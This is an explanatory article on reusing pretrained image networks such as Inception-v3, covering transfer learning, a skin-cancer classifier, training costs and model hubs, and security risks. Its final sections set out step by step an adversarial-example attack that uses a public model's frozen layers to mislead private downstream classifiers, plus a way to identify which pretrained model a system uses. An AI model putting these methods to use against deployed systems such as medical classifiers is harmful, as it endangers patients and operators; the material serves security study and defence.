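# Secure sharing and reuse of pretrained neural networks

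## What a pretrained network is and how it is reused

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. A procedure called training sets them: it runs the program on example after example and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. For a large network this takes more data and computing power than most developers have, so many of them start from a network that someone else has trained and published, and adapt it to a task of their own. The published network is a pretrained model, and what the developer makes from it is a downstream model. (Security researchers often say "teacher" and "student" instead.)

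Reusing a pretrained network creates a security problem because the developer depends on a file from strangers, and anyone who wants to attack the finished system can often download the same file. Researchers study how attackers can exploit this, how well the known defences work, and whether publishers should release the weights of powerful models at all.

### Inception-v3

Inception-v3 is a convenient example of a pretrained network. It is an image classifier from Google that takes a photograph and names the object in it. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced it and described its structure layer by layer. Inception-v3 is small and old by the standards of 2026, but the way people reuse pretrained networks has changed less than the networks have.

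A layer takes in a block of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the result on. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) describes a network as a composition of such weighted operations, with layers grouped into blocks and blocks into larger parts. Most layers in an image network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window, say three pixels by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a matching grid of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer slides its own windows across the stack of maps.

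Inception-v3 takes in a photograph as 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Ordinary convolutional layers first reduce this to a 35 × 35 grid. Ten Inception modules follow, each of which runs several small convolutions side by side on the same input and stacks the results. Across these modules, the grid shrinks to 17 × 17 and then 8 × 8, while the number of feature maps grows to 2,048. A pooling step reduces each map to a single number. The last layer turns those 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

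The design is mostly meant to reduce the number of weights and the amount of computation. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights, but two 3 × 3 filters applied one after the other cover the same area with 18, which is 28% fewer. In the middle of the network, Szegedy and colleagues went further and used a 1 × 7 filter followed by a 7 × 1 filter. The whole model has fewer than 25 million weights and needs about five billion multiplications and additions per image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, give its depth as 48 layers, the usual figure, while Szegedy and colleagues give 42 for the Inception-v2 layout that version 3 refines.

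Google trained Inception-v3 on about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection that labels each picture with one of 1,000 classes. Training needs a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an output is. Here the loss is essentially minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to each class's score is p − q, where p is the probability the network gave that class and q, the target, is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. If the correct label is "tabby cat" and the network gives it a probability of 0.3, the slope is −0.7, and the training program changes the weights, layer by layer from last to first, to raise that score. Szegedy and colleagues spread a tenth of the target total evenly over all 1,000 classes to keep the network from becoming overconfident, which cut the error rate by about 0.2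 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues report that training the network took two weeks on eight graphics processors. After training, the network's first guess was wrong on 21.2% of test photographs, and its top five guesses did not include the correct class on 5.6%.

Inception-v3 belongs to a family of models that began with GoogLeNet, introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). That paper took the codename Inception from an earlier paper, "Network in network", and the internet meme "we need to go deeper". GoogLeNet had a twelfth of the weights of the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and was much more accurate. *Xception* (2016) lists the successive versions as GoogLeNet (Inception V1), V2, V3 and then Inception-ResNet. Google released at least two sets of weights for the Inception-v3 architecture, one dated December 2015 and one August 2016, so a developer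 who wants to know what is inside a downstream model needs to know which set it started from.

### The feature extractor and the classifier

A program that sorts pictures into those 1,000 classes has little use outside Google. The valuable part is everything before the last layer. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical system as two functions. The feature extractor f turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector, v = f(x). The classifier g turns that vector into an answer, y = g(v), so the complete system is g(f(x)).

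In Inception-v3, f covers all the layers up to the 2,048 numbers, and g is the last layer. To reuse the model, a developer keeps f and replaces g. If the new g is a single layer, it computes W·f(x) + b, where W is a table with 2,048 weights for each class and b is one constant for each class. A system that sorts moles into benign and malignant has two classes, so it needs 4,098 new numbers. The rest, well over 20 million, are already in the downloaded model.

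This works because f is not very specific to ImageNet. The early layers of an image network respond to lines, edges and similar features, which are as common in X-rays and road signs as in pictures of cats. Szegedy and colleagues remarked that networks that were better at ImageNet classification also tended to be better starting points for other vision tasks.

Davis and colleagues distinguish adaptation, the kind of reuse just described, from two other kinds. In conceptual reuse, an engineer rebuilds a network from a published description. In deployment reuse, an engineer converts a finished network to run unchanged on other hardware or software. An engineer who rebuilds Inception-v3 from the paper and trains it on fresh data uses none of Google's weights, and so avoids any faults or tampering in them. Adaptation and deployment reuse can pass on these problems because both use the original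 weights.

### How many layers to retrain

A developer who adapts a pretrained model has to decide how much of it to leave unchanged. A frozen layer is one whose weights the developer copies and never changes. Fine-tuning is further training of some or all of the copied weights on new data. Wang and colleagues sort the options by the number of frozen layers, K, in a network of N layers.

When K = N − 1, the developer freezes the whole feature extractor and trains only the new last layer. This option requires the least computation and is the usual choice when the new task closely resembles the old one. Many software frameworks had made it their default by 2018.

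With a smaller K, the early layers stay frozen while the later ones change along with the classifier. This lets more of the model adapt, and tends to work better when the tasks are less similar and the developer has more data.

With K = 0, no weights are frozen, so training starts from the pretrained weights and can change all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend this when the new task differs a lot from the original and there is enough data.

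They tried all three on four tasks. The face recogniser started from VGG-Face, a network for recognising the faces of different people. The other three started from networks trained on ImageNet. For the middle option, they tested every possible K and kept the best.

| Task | Training images | Only last layer trained | Later layers trained | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 90 per person | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers frozen) | 75.85% |
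| Irises (1,000 people) | 16,000 | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16 frozen) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 39,209 | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16 frozen) | 94.39% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 6,149 | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50 frozen) | 95.59% |

The choice of which layers to train can greatly affect accuracy. On flowers, training only the last layer got fewer than half the pictures right, while fine-tuning every layer got nearly all of them right. On faces, training only the last layer worked better, which fits the advice about similar tasks. The iris recognition result fits that advice less well, because training only the last layer was slightly better even though telling eyes apart is very different from sorting ImageNet photographs. The likely reason is that there were only about 16 pictures per person, too few to retrain many layers well.

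Wang and colleagues found further support for this when they cut the face data from 90 pictures per person to 50. Accuracy collapsed to 19.1% with only 13 layers frozen but stayed at 97.69% with all but the last layer frozen. Starting from pretrained weights at all made the biggest difference. Ten pictures per person were enough for 93.47% accuracy, whereas the same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing.

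Developers with little data have the most to gain from a pretrained model, but they are also pushed towards freezing nearly all of it. Their finished systems therefore contain long stretches of weights identical to those in a public file.

### A skin-lesion classifier

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known medical system built on Inception-v3. The system was designed to judge skin lesions from ordinary photographs, which vary in lighting, angle and zoom. Earlier attempts had typically used fewer than a thousand images. Esteva and colleagues gathered 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases from online dermatology collections and Stanford's hospital, a huge collection for dermatology but about a tenth the size of ImageNet.

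They copied Inception-v3's architecture and ImageNet weights, and replaced the final layer, which had 1,000 everyday classes, with a new one that had 757, each a disease or a small group of similar diseases. By the arithmetic above, the new layer holds about 1.55 million numbers with no counterpart in Google's model. They then fine-tuned every layer, starting from the copied weights, so this is the K = 0 case. They resized each photograph to the 299 × 299 pixels that the original network takes as input, and rotated, cropped and flipped the training pictures to increase their number by a factor of 720.

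The 757 classes are finer than a doctor needs. To get the probability of melanoma, the program adds up the probabilities of all the melanoma classes. Esteva and colleagues found that training on fine classes and adding up the probabilities afterwards worked better than training directly on a few broad classes.

The system was right 72.1% of the time when sorting lesions into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a growth). Two dermatologists who judged a subset of the same images scored 65.56% and 66.0%. The gap was much smaller with nine classes, where the system scored 55.4% and the dermatologists 53.3% and 55.0%. These results are weak evidence that the system beats doctors, because only two doctors were tested and the "correct" answers were often a dermatologist's opinion with no biopsy to confirm it. Esteva and colleagues call this measure inconclusive and take it only as a sign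 that the network had learned relevant information.

Their stronger evidence comes from lesions with a biopsy result. In three tests, one on common skin cancers and two on melanoma, at least 21 dermatologists looked at images and decided whether to biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. The program outputs a probability of malignancy, so its users can set the alarm threshold low to catch more cancers or high to raise fewer false alarms. At matching settings, it did better than most of the dermatologists in each test. The samples were modest, with 33 melanomas among the 130 ordinary photographs of moles, and the doctors worked only from pictures. Esteva and colleagues wrote that the system still needed testing in real clinics. A later dermatology paper, *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, objected that Esteva's team had neither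 released their data nor tested on a public benchmark, so other groups could not reproduce the result.

For security, the exact accuracy matters less than how the system was built. A medical team that didn't need to design its own network took weights that an internet company had trained on photographs of everyday things and used them to build a system that might influence decisions about cancer.

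### Reuse in 2016 and in 2026

Ji and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how common such reuse was. They searched the description files of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least ten updates in 2016 for machine-learning vocabulary, and found 16,167 projects that matched. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five well-known image networks: VGG (931 projects), GoogLeNet (466), ResNet (341), AlexNet (303) and Inception-v3 (190). Some projects used more than one, so these figures add up to more than 2,220. The keyword search is crude, but the count leaves out all other pretrained models, so reuse in general was probably more common than 13.7% suggests.

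Ten years later, most sharing runs through model hubs, websites where anyone can publish and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. That figure counts published models, whereas Ji and colleagues counted projects that used one, so the two don't measure the same growth. Most models on the hub get little use. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

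Many of these models are adaptations of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps their family trees and finds, for example, 146 descendants of one IBM language model. Some adaptations are fine-tuned versions. Others are adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen, much as in the K = N − 1 case. Quantized copies store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merges combine the weights of several models. The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, puts it at 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026.

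The chains of adaptation have also grown longer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two adaptations away from an original. Esteva and colleagues could start from a network that its makers had described in a research paper, but a developer in 2026 may well start from one person's quantized copy of another's fine-tuned version, and has to trust everyone in the chain. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other groups' models in more convenient forms.

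### What an attacker can know

Security researchers classify attacks partly by how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and all its weights, and can run it privately as often as they like. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box attacks are far more powerful, but researchers long considered them somewhat unrealistic because few companies publish the structure and weights of the models in their products.

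Reuse weakens the protection that comes from keeping a model's weights secret. A hospital or company may keep the weights of its downstream model secret, so that outsiders have only black-box access to it. But if the underlying pretrained model is public, outsiders have white-box access to most of the design and to the exact weights of any layers that stayed frozen. Keeping the pretrained model private wouldn't necessarily help much because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker could obtain it by posing as an ordinary customer.

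Reusing a pretrained model carries three risks, which call for different defences. First, even a model that nobody has tampered with can have weaknesses, which an attacker can find by studying its public weights and exploit by slightly altering an input, such as a photograph of a mole. Second, someone can tamper with a model before the developer downloads it, so that it works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses, as Ji and colleagues did to a skin-cancer screening system. Third, models are distributed as files, and files in some formats can run hidden code on the user's computer as soon as they are opened.

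## Who can train large networks and who depends on shared ones

Developers accept these risks because a downloaded model lets them build things they could not build alone. Wang and colleagues called this the prevailing consensus in 2018: a few organisations train large models and share them, and everyone else adapts them. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made much the same case for open models, arguing that startups, universities and public institutions can use them without each having to train their own. The argument has three premises:

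1. Training a good network from scratch is beyond most groups' means.
2. Adapting someone else's network gives most of the benefit for a small part of the data and computing.
3. The organisations that can train good networks will go on publishing them.

If all of these are true, sharing gives many people good models they would otherwise lack. But they are not equally true of every model, and training costs have changed so much since 2016 that Inception-v3 is now a poor example of the first.

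### What training costs

Wang and colleagues support the claim about cost with Inception-v3, which they say took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Szegedy and colleagues, who designed the network, describe a different run, in which they trained 50 copies in parallel, each on its own GPU and processing 32 images at a time, for 100 passes through the training photographs. They do not say how long this took.

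The two-week figure probably comes from a Google blog post, *Train your own image classifier with Inception in TensorFlow* (Shlens, 2016). Shlens wrote that Google could train the model to its best performance in about two weeks on a desktop computer with eight Tesla K40 cards. That is 2,688 GPU-hours, which was a serious expense for a small clinic at the time. But the training photographs were public, and a well-equipped university department, not just a large company, could probably have trained this network even in 2016.

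Training soon became much cheaper. Stanford's DAWN research project kept a public table of how much time and money teams needed to train an image network on ImageNet. A run qualified once the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 93% of test pictures, slightly below Inception-v3's 94.4%. In October 2017 the project's own entry took ten days on eight rented GPUs and cost $1,112.64. In March 2020 a team at Alibaba did it in 22 minutes on one rented machine for $7.43. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this as a roughly 150-fold drop in cost.

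Contest entries understate what most people would pay, because specialists tune them to reach the target quickly and then stop. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports a more ordinary training time for ResNet-50 of about ten days on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. ResNet-50 has about as many weights as Inception-v3. A training guide on Mintlify puts the rental price of an H100 in early 2026 at about $3 an hour, so that run would cost around $720. Training a network like Inception-v3 today therefore probably costs between $10 and $1,000, depending mostly on the engineers' skill.

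Older language models have become cheap to train too. According to the same guide, OpenAI took 168 hours to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a hobbyist can now train a better model in under three hours for less than $100.

The largest models, by contrast, have become more expensive to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run over time, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The record was under a million dollars a decade ago and had reached hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. In that study, hardware made up 47–67% of development costs, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%.

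A final training run is also a small part of the total cost, because a laboratory first has to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. That $500 million would pay for almost 700,000 of the $720 runs.

University groups can pretrain some mid-sized models themselves. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics about their hardware and measured how long various models would take to train on it. One was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, about 40 times as many as Inception-v3. Its original training used 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics could reproduce the model with about a third of that GPU time, and took this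 as evidence against the common assumption that academics cannot pretrain models.

A hospital no longer needs Google to train a general-purpose image network, but it still downloads one because that is free and takes minutes. Like most companies and universities, it has no prospect of training a language model close to the best.

### What reuse saves

The best evidence that reuse saves data comes from Wang and colleagues' face recogniser. Ten pictures per person were enough when it started from pretrained weights, but not when it started from random ones. More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, a poster by Wang, Yao and colleagues on the same attack, compared the two methods on the same faces. The adapted model, trained on 90 pictures per person, reached 98.55% accuracy, while a model with the same structure but random starting weights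 reached 42.31%.

This is close to the ideal case for reuse, however. The pretrained model, VGG-Face, had already learned from 2.6 million pictures to tell 2,622 people apart, so the new task differed only in the faces. Medical images are a harder test, and the results on them are much less impressive.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They started some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They also designed a family of small, plain convolutional networks, called CBR, to test whether the task needed a large network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who needs a specialist than to a randomly chosen one who does not, which is 50% for random guessing.

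| Network | Weights | About 200,000 images, random start | About 200,000 images, pretrained | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6% | 96.7% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
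| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | – | – |

With plenty of training images, Google's pretrained weights improved Inception-v3 by a tenth of a percentage point. A network one-twentieth of its size, with no pretraining, was less than a percentage point behind. On chest X-rays, pretraining made ResNet-50 slightly better at detecting two conditions and slightly worse at detecting three.

Pretraining helped more when Raghu and colleagues cut the eye data to 5,000 images, but mainly for the large network, ResNet-50. Starting from random weights, ResNet-50 did worse than the smaller networks, presumably because 5,000 images are too few to train 23.6 million weights. Pretraining therefore partly made up for choosing an oversized network.

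To find which parts of the pretrained model were useful, Raghu and colleagues also compared what each layer computed before and after training on the medical images. Pretrained networks stayed closer to their starting point than randomly started ones only in the lowest couple of layers, so any real reuse of features probably happened there. Some of the benefit did not depend on features, since training still became much faster when they kept only the scale of the pretrained weights and discarded the patterns in them.

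*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) takes the small benefit from ImageNet as a sign that differences between its pictures and medical images limit how much it helps. An ImageNet picture usually has one obvious subject, such as a dog, while a doctor looking at a retina may be searching for tiny red dots in a large image that otherwise looks normal.

*HistoTransfer* (2021), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes later experiments by Ke and colleagues in which ImageNet pretraining significantly improved results on chest X-rays, where Raghu and colleagues had found mixed effects. Ke and colleagues could also remove the final blocks of the pretrained networks without a significant loss in performance, which fits the finding that the early layers are the useful ones. Both teams found that a network's ImageNet score did not predict its performance on medical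 images.

*Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) summarises a larger study that varied network size from 24 million to 380 million weights and pretraining set size from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to 300 million. Bigger networks and bigger pretraining sets were key to getting a benefit on medical images. If that is right, the pretrained models that help medicine most are the ones a hospital would find hardest to train for itself.

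The skin-lesion classifier falls between the faces and the retinas. Esteva and colleagues had 129,450 images, closer to the number at which Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining barely mattered than to the number at which it helped. But their images were ordinary photographs, which look more like ImageNet pictures than retinal scans do. Google's weights probably helped, but perhaps less than the fame of the example suggests.

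Reuse once saved a lot of computing as well. In O'Reilly's *Dive into TensorFlow with Linux*, retraining Inception on a personal photo collection took under ten minutes with a GPU, while the original training had taken two weeks. The retrained network classified 91.2% of the test pictures correctly. But a developer with a small dataset can also train a new network on that dataset alone, without repeating the original training. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, training ResNet-50 from scratch on a collection of 102 kinds of flower took 30 minutes. For small image tasks, reuse therefore saves little computing, and the reason to do it is better accuracy from scarce data.

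Hardly any developer could train a large language model from scratch, so one who can't download a model will probably pay for access to a closed one or make do with a much smaller one.

### Who can afford to publish

The continued supply of good models depends on the few organisations that can pay for them. By Epoch AI's count, which converts every AI chip into an equivalent number of H100s, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

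Much of this hardware is for rent, so ownership is only one measure of concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but they are among its largest users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest goes to uses such as recommending social media posts, running open-weight models, and smaller developers' projects.

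This leaves room for other organisations to train and publish models, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

In a simplified example from May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that if the top two companies had 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The example is not a forecast, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation. But smaller developers were already feeling the competition, as GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

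Most companies with the strongest models do not publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private, although OpenAI and Google have released smaller open models. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the main families include GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that other people now alter and republish GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models".

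Good models have kept coming out so far, but it is unclear how long their publishers will find it worth paying for them. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *The finances of AI*. A company in that position may give models away to win users, but it has no obligation to publish the next version and could decide that it needs to charge for its best models.

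Nvidia's reasons for publishing may be more durable. It sells chips, and anyone who downloads a large model needs chips to run it, so Nvidia can profit from a model that it gives away. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. In July 2026 it joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing an open letter in favour of open weights.

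### The sale of Hugging Face

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website through which most of this sharing happens, for $12.93 billion, a deal it announced in September 2026. The price is not much more than Anthropic spent on computing in that one quarter. More than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies use the site.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*). In late October, the US Department of Justice was examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department was already conducting a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*).

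Nvidia has promised that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that users will remain free to choose their own chips and cloud companies. This addresses the worry that a chipmaker might favour models that run best on its own hardware. But Nvidia made the promises in a blog post, which gives users no way to enforce them. An owner could also favour its own products without breaking any of them, for instance by testing and documenting some models more carefully than others.

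### Access and independence

A developer who has downloaded a model's weights has lasting access to the model, because the publisher cannot take that copy back. A customer of a closed model has less secure access, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Independence from the publisher is harder to get, since it means being able to rebuild the model, or fix a fault from its original training, without the publisher's help.

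Google released a trained version of Inception-v3 at the end of 2015. Shlens recounts that many users said they would rather have a version they could train themselves. In March 2016, Google released the training code, along with a new set of pretrained weights. Since ImageNet was already public, anyone with eight suitable GPUs could then train their own Inception-v3 without needing anything more from Google.

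Users of an open-weight language model can fine-tune it, and may hide some of its faults that way, but they usually depend on its publisher for a new version trained from scratch. Publishers often keep the training data private, and few users could afford to repeat the training even if they had the data.

Developers also depend on the hub to keep models available. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up, as Stokel-Walker reports. There were good reasons to remove it, but the case shows that one company decides what stays available. A program that downloads its model from the hub each time it starts will fail if the model disappears. Keeping a private copy solves that problem at almost no cost, but the developer still depends just as much on whoever trained the model.

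A medical team like Esteva's could now train its own Inception-v3 on ImageNet for perhaps several hundred dollars. It would still have to trust ImageNet's pictures and labels, but it would avoid the risk of downloading weights that someone had tampered with, and attackers would have no public copy of its weights to study. Having no public copy matters all the more because a weakness in one widely shared model can affect many systems at once.

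The team might not need ImageNet. In Raghu and colleagues' test with 5,000 eye images, the best small network trained from scratch came within one percentage point of the pretrained ResNet-50. Some teams would accept that loss to have a network whose weights they had produced entirely themselves. A developer who has ten pictures per person or needs a large language model doesn't have that choice.

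## Adversarial examples built from the public model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an unaltered model gets it wrong. For example, changes too faint to see could make a skin-lesion classifier label a photograph of a harmless mole as malignant. Anyone with a model's weights can make such images fairly easily, because they can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the output. If a private downstream model keeps layers of the public model frozen, an attacker can do this calculation on the public copy of those layers.

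Wang and colleagues used this principle to build an attack in 2018. Their attacker has the pretrained model and knows which layers the developer froze, but cannot see the rest of the downstream model or its training images. The attacker alters an image privately and sends the system only that image. Black-box attacks that work by trial and error, by contrast, usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries, according to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), and a system's owner can notice or limit that many.

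### Matching a target inside the network

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source is the one to alter, and the target is a picture from the class that the attacker wants the system to report. If the developer froze the first K layers, the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the target through the first K layers of the pretrained model and record the numbers that come out. These are the target's internal representation at layer K.
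2. Run the source through the same layers and measure how far its representation is from the target's.
3. Calculate which small changes to the source's pixels would reduce that distance, and make them.
4. Repeat, while keeping the total change to the picture below a fixed limit.

In symbols, the attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that will

minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

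Here x_s is the source, x_t is the target, and T_K is the function that the first K layers compute (T stands for "teacher"). D is the distance between two representations, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The distance d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and P is the limit on that difference.

For d, Wang and colleagues used a measure called DSSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of neighbouring pixels and is meant to track the differences people notice. It is 0 for identical pictures and can rise to 1. They set P at 0.003 for faces and could not see the changes when they inspected the results. When they limited the pixel-by-pixel distance instead, the attack had a similar success rate but often left "tattoo-like" patterns on the faces.

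The attack enforces the limit by adding a penalty, λ·(max(d − P, 0))², to the quantity the program minimises. The penalty is zero while the size of the change, d, stays within P, and beyond that it grows with the square of the excess. λ sets how strict the penalty is. Each pair of pictures took 2,000 rounds of adjustment, or about two minutes on one graphics card.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can run an untargeted version of the attack. The attacker tries several target pictures from different classes and keeps the result closest to its target. Five targets were enough for a high success rate.

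### Why a match fixes the answer

Suppose a clinic freezes the extractor and trains only a new last layer, with two classes. To keep the arithmetic short, let the extractor produce two numbers, v₁ and v₂, where Inception-v3 produces 2,048. Say the clinic's training gives these formulas, which the attacker never sees:

- malignant score = 2v₁ − v₂
- benign score = −v₁ + 2v₂

| Picture | v₁, v₂ | Malignant score | Benign score | Answer |
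|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: a harmless mole | 1, 3 | −1 | 5 | Benign |
| Target: a melanoma | 4, 1 | 7 | −2 | Malignant |
| Altered source, exact match | 4, 1 | 7 | −2 | Malignant |
| Altered source, near match | 3.8, 1.2 | 6.4 | −1.4 | Malignant |

The last layer receives only v₁ and v₂. If the altered mole picture produces 4 and 1, as the melanoma picture does, the layer gives both pictures the same scores. Different formulas would change the scores, but the two pictures' scores would still match. The same holds if the clinic trains five new layers on top of the frozen ones, since their only input is v₁ and v₂.

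An exact match is rarely possible within the limit P, but a close one can be enough. With these formulas, the answer is "malignant" whenever v₁ is greater than v₂, and the melanoma's point (4, 1) is about 2.12 from the line where the answer changes. Any picture whose point is within 2.12 of the melanoma's therefore gets the same answer, and the near match is 0.28 away. The attacker can measure the 0.28 using the public model but does not know the 2.12, because it depends on the clinic's private weights.

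The side-by-side convolutions in Inception-v3's modules do not protect it from this attack. The attacker can match the numbers at a module's output, where all the branches end and from which the next module takes its only input. Matching just one branch could let the others carry the difference between the pictures forward. Wang and colleagues point out that the principle therefore holds between blocks, even in networks with branches or shortcuts inside them. The attack is simpler still when a developer freezes the whole extractor, because all the information the classifier receives about a picture is in the extractor's final 2,048 numbers.

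### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate version of each of their four downstream models. For targeted attacks, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures and counted an attack as successful only if the model output the target's class. For faces, this often meant making the model mistake an actor for an actress with different hair, skin tone and lighting.

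| Task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked best where the developer had frozen every layer except the last, as developers with little data usually do. The untargeted result for irises is less impressive than it looks, because that model was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance produced a wrong answer.

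Freezing fewer layers helps partly because it forces the attacker to match the output of an earlier layer. Early layers detect lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. When Wang and colleagues targeted layer 13 or later of the face model, targeted attacks succeeded at least 88.4% of the time, but at layer 10 or earlier the rate fell to 1.2%. For traffic signs, the best layer to attack was layer 10, the last frozen one. The developer's training had changed the weights of later layers, so an attacker targeting them was matching outputs that the downstream model no longer produced.

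Fine-tuning every layer does not always defeat the attack, although it seemed to for the flower model. Wang and colleagues also built a classifier that tells ants from bees, following a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit from Facebook. Targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time with the extractor frozen and 87.4% of the time with every layer fine-tuned. The attacks probably still worked because the tutorial's training barely changed the weights, with only 25 passes through the data and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.001. The flower model had 150 passes at ten times that rate. The number of classes probably matters too, since with only two, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted, whereas the flower model had 102.

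Esteva's team fine-tuned every layer of Inception-v3 to build the skin-lesion classifier, so an attacker could not rely on Google's file to predict its internal numbers exactly. How much protection that gave depends on how far the weights moved. A system that sorts moles into benign and malignant also gives the attacker the same two-class advantage as the ants-and-bees classifier.

### Identifying the pretrained model

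An attacker may not know which pretrained model a system uses, but only a few candidates are popular, and Wang and colleagues found a way to test them one by one.

When only the last layer is new, the system's scores are W·f(x) + b, where f(x) is the feature extractor's output and only W and b are private. For each candidate extractor, the attacker uses the same matching procedure to make an image whose output f(x) is as close to all zeros as possible. If the system uses that extractor, the scores are approximately b, whose entries are nearly equal in practice. Otherwise, the system's actual extractor produces values that aren't close to zero, and the scores vary widely.

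To measure this spread, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and 1 at the greatest possible inequality. Across seven downstream models, each built on a different pretrained model, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right guess and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test used ten images per candidate and could distinguish even the 2015 and 2016 weights of Inception-v3.

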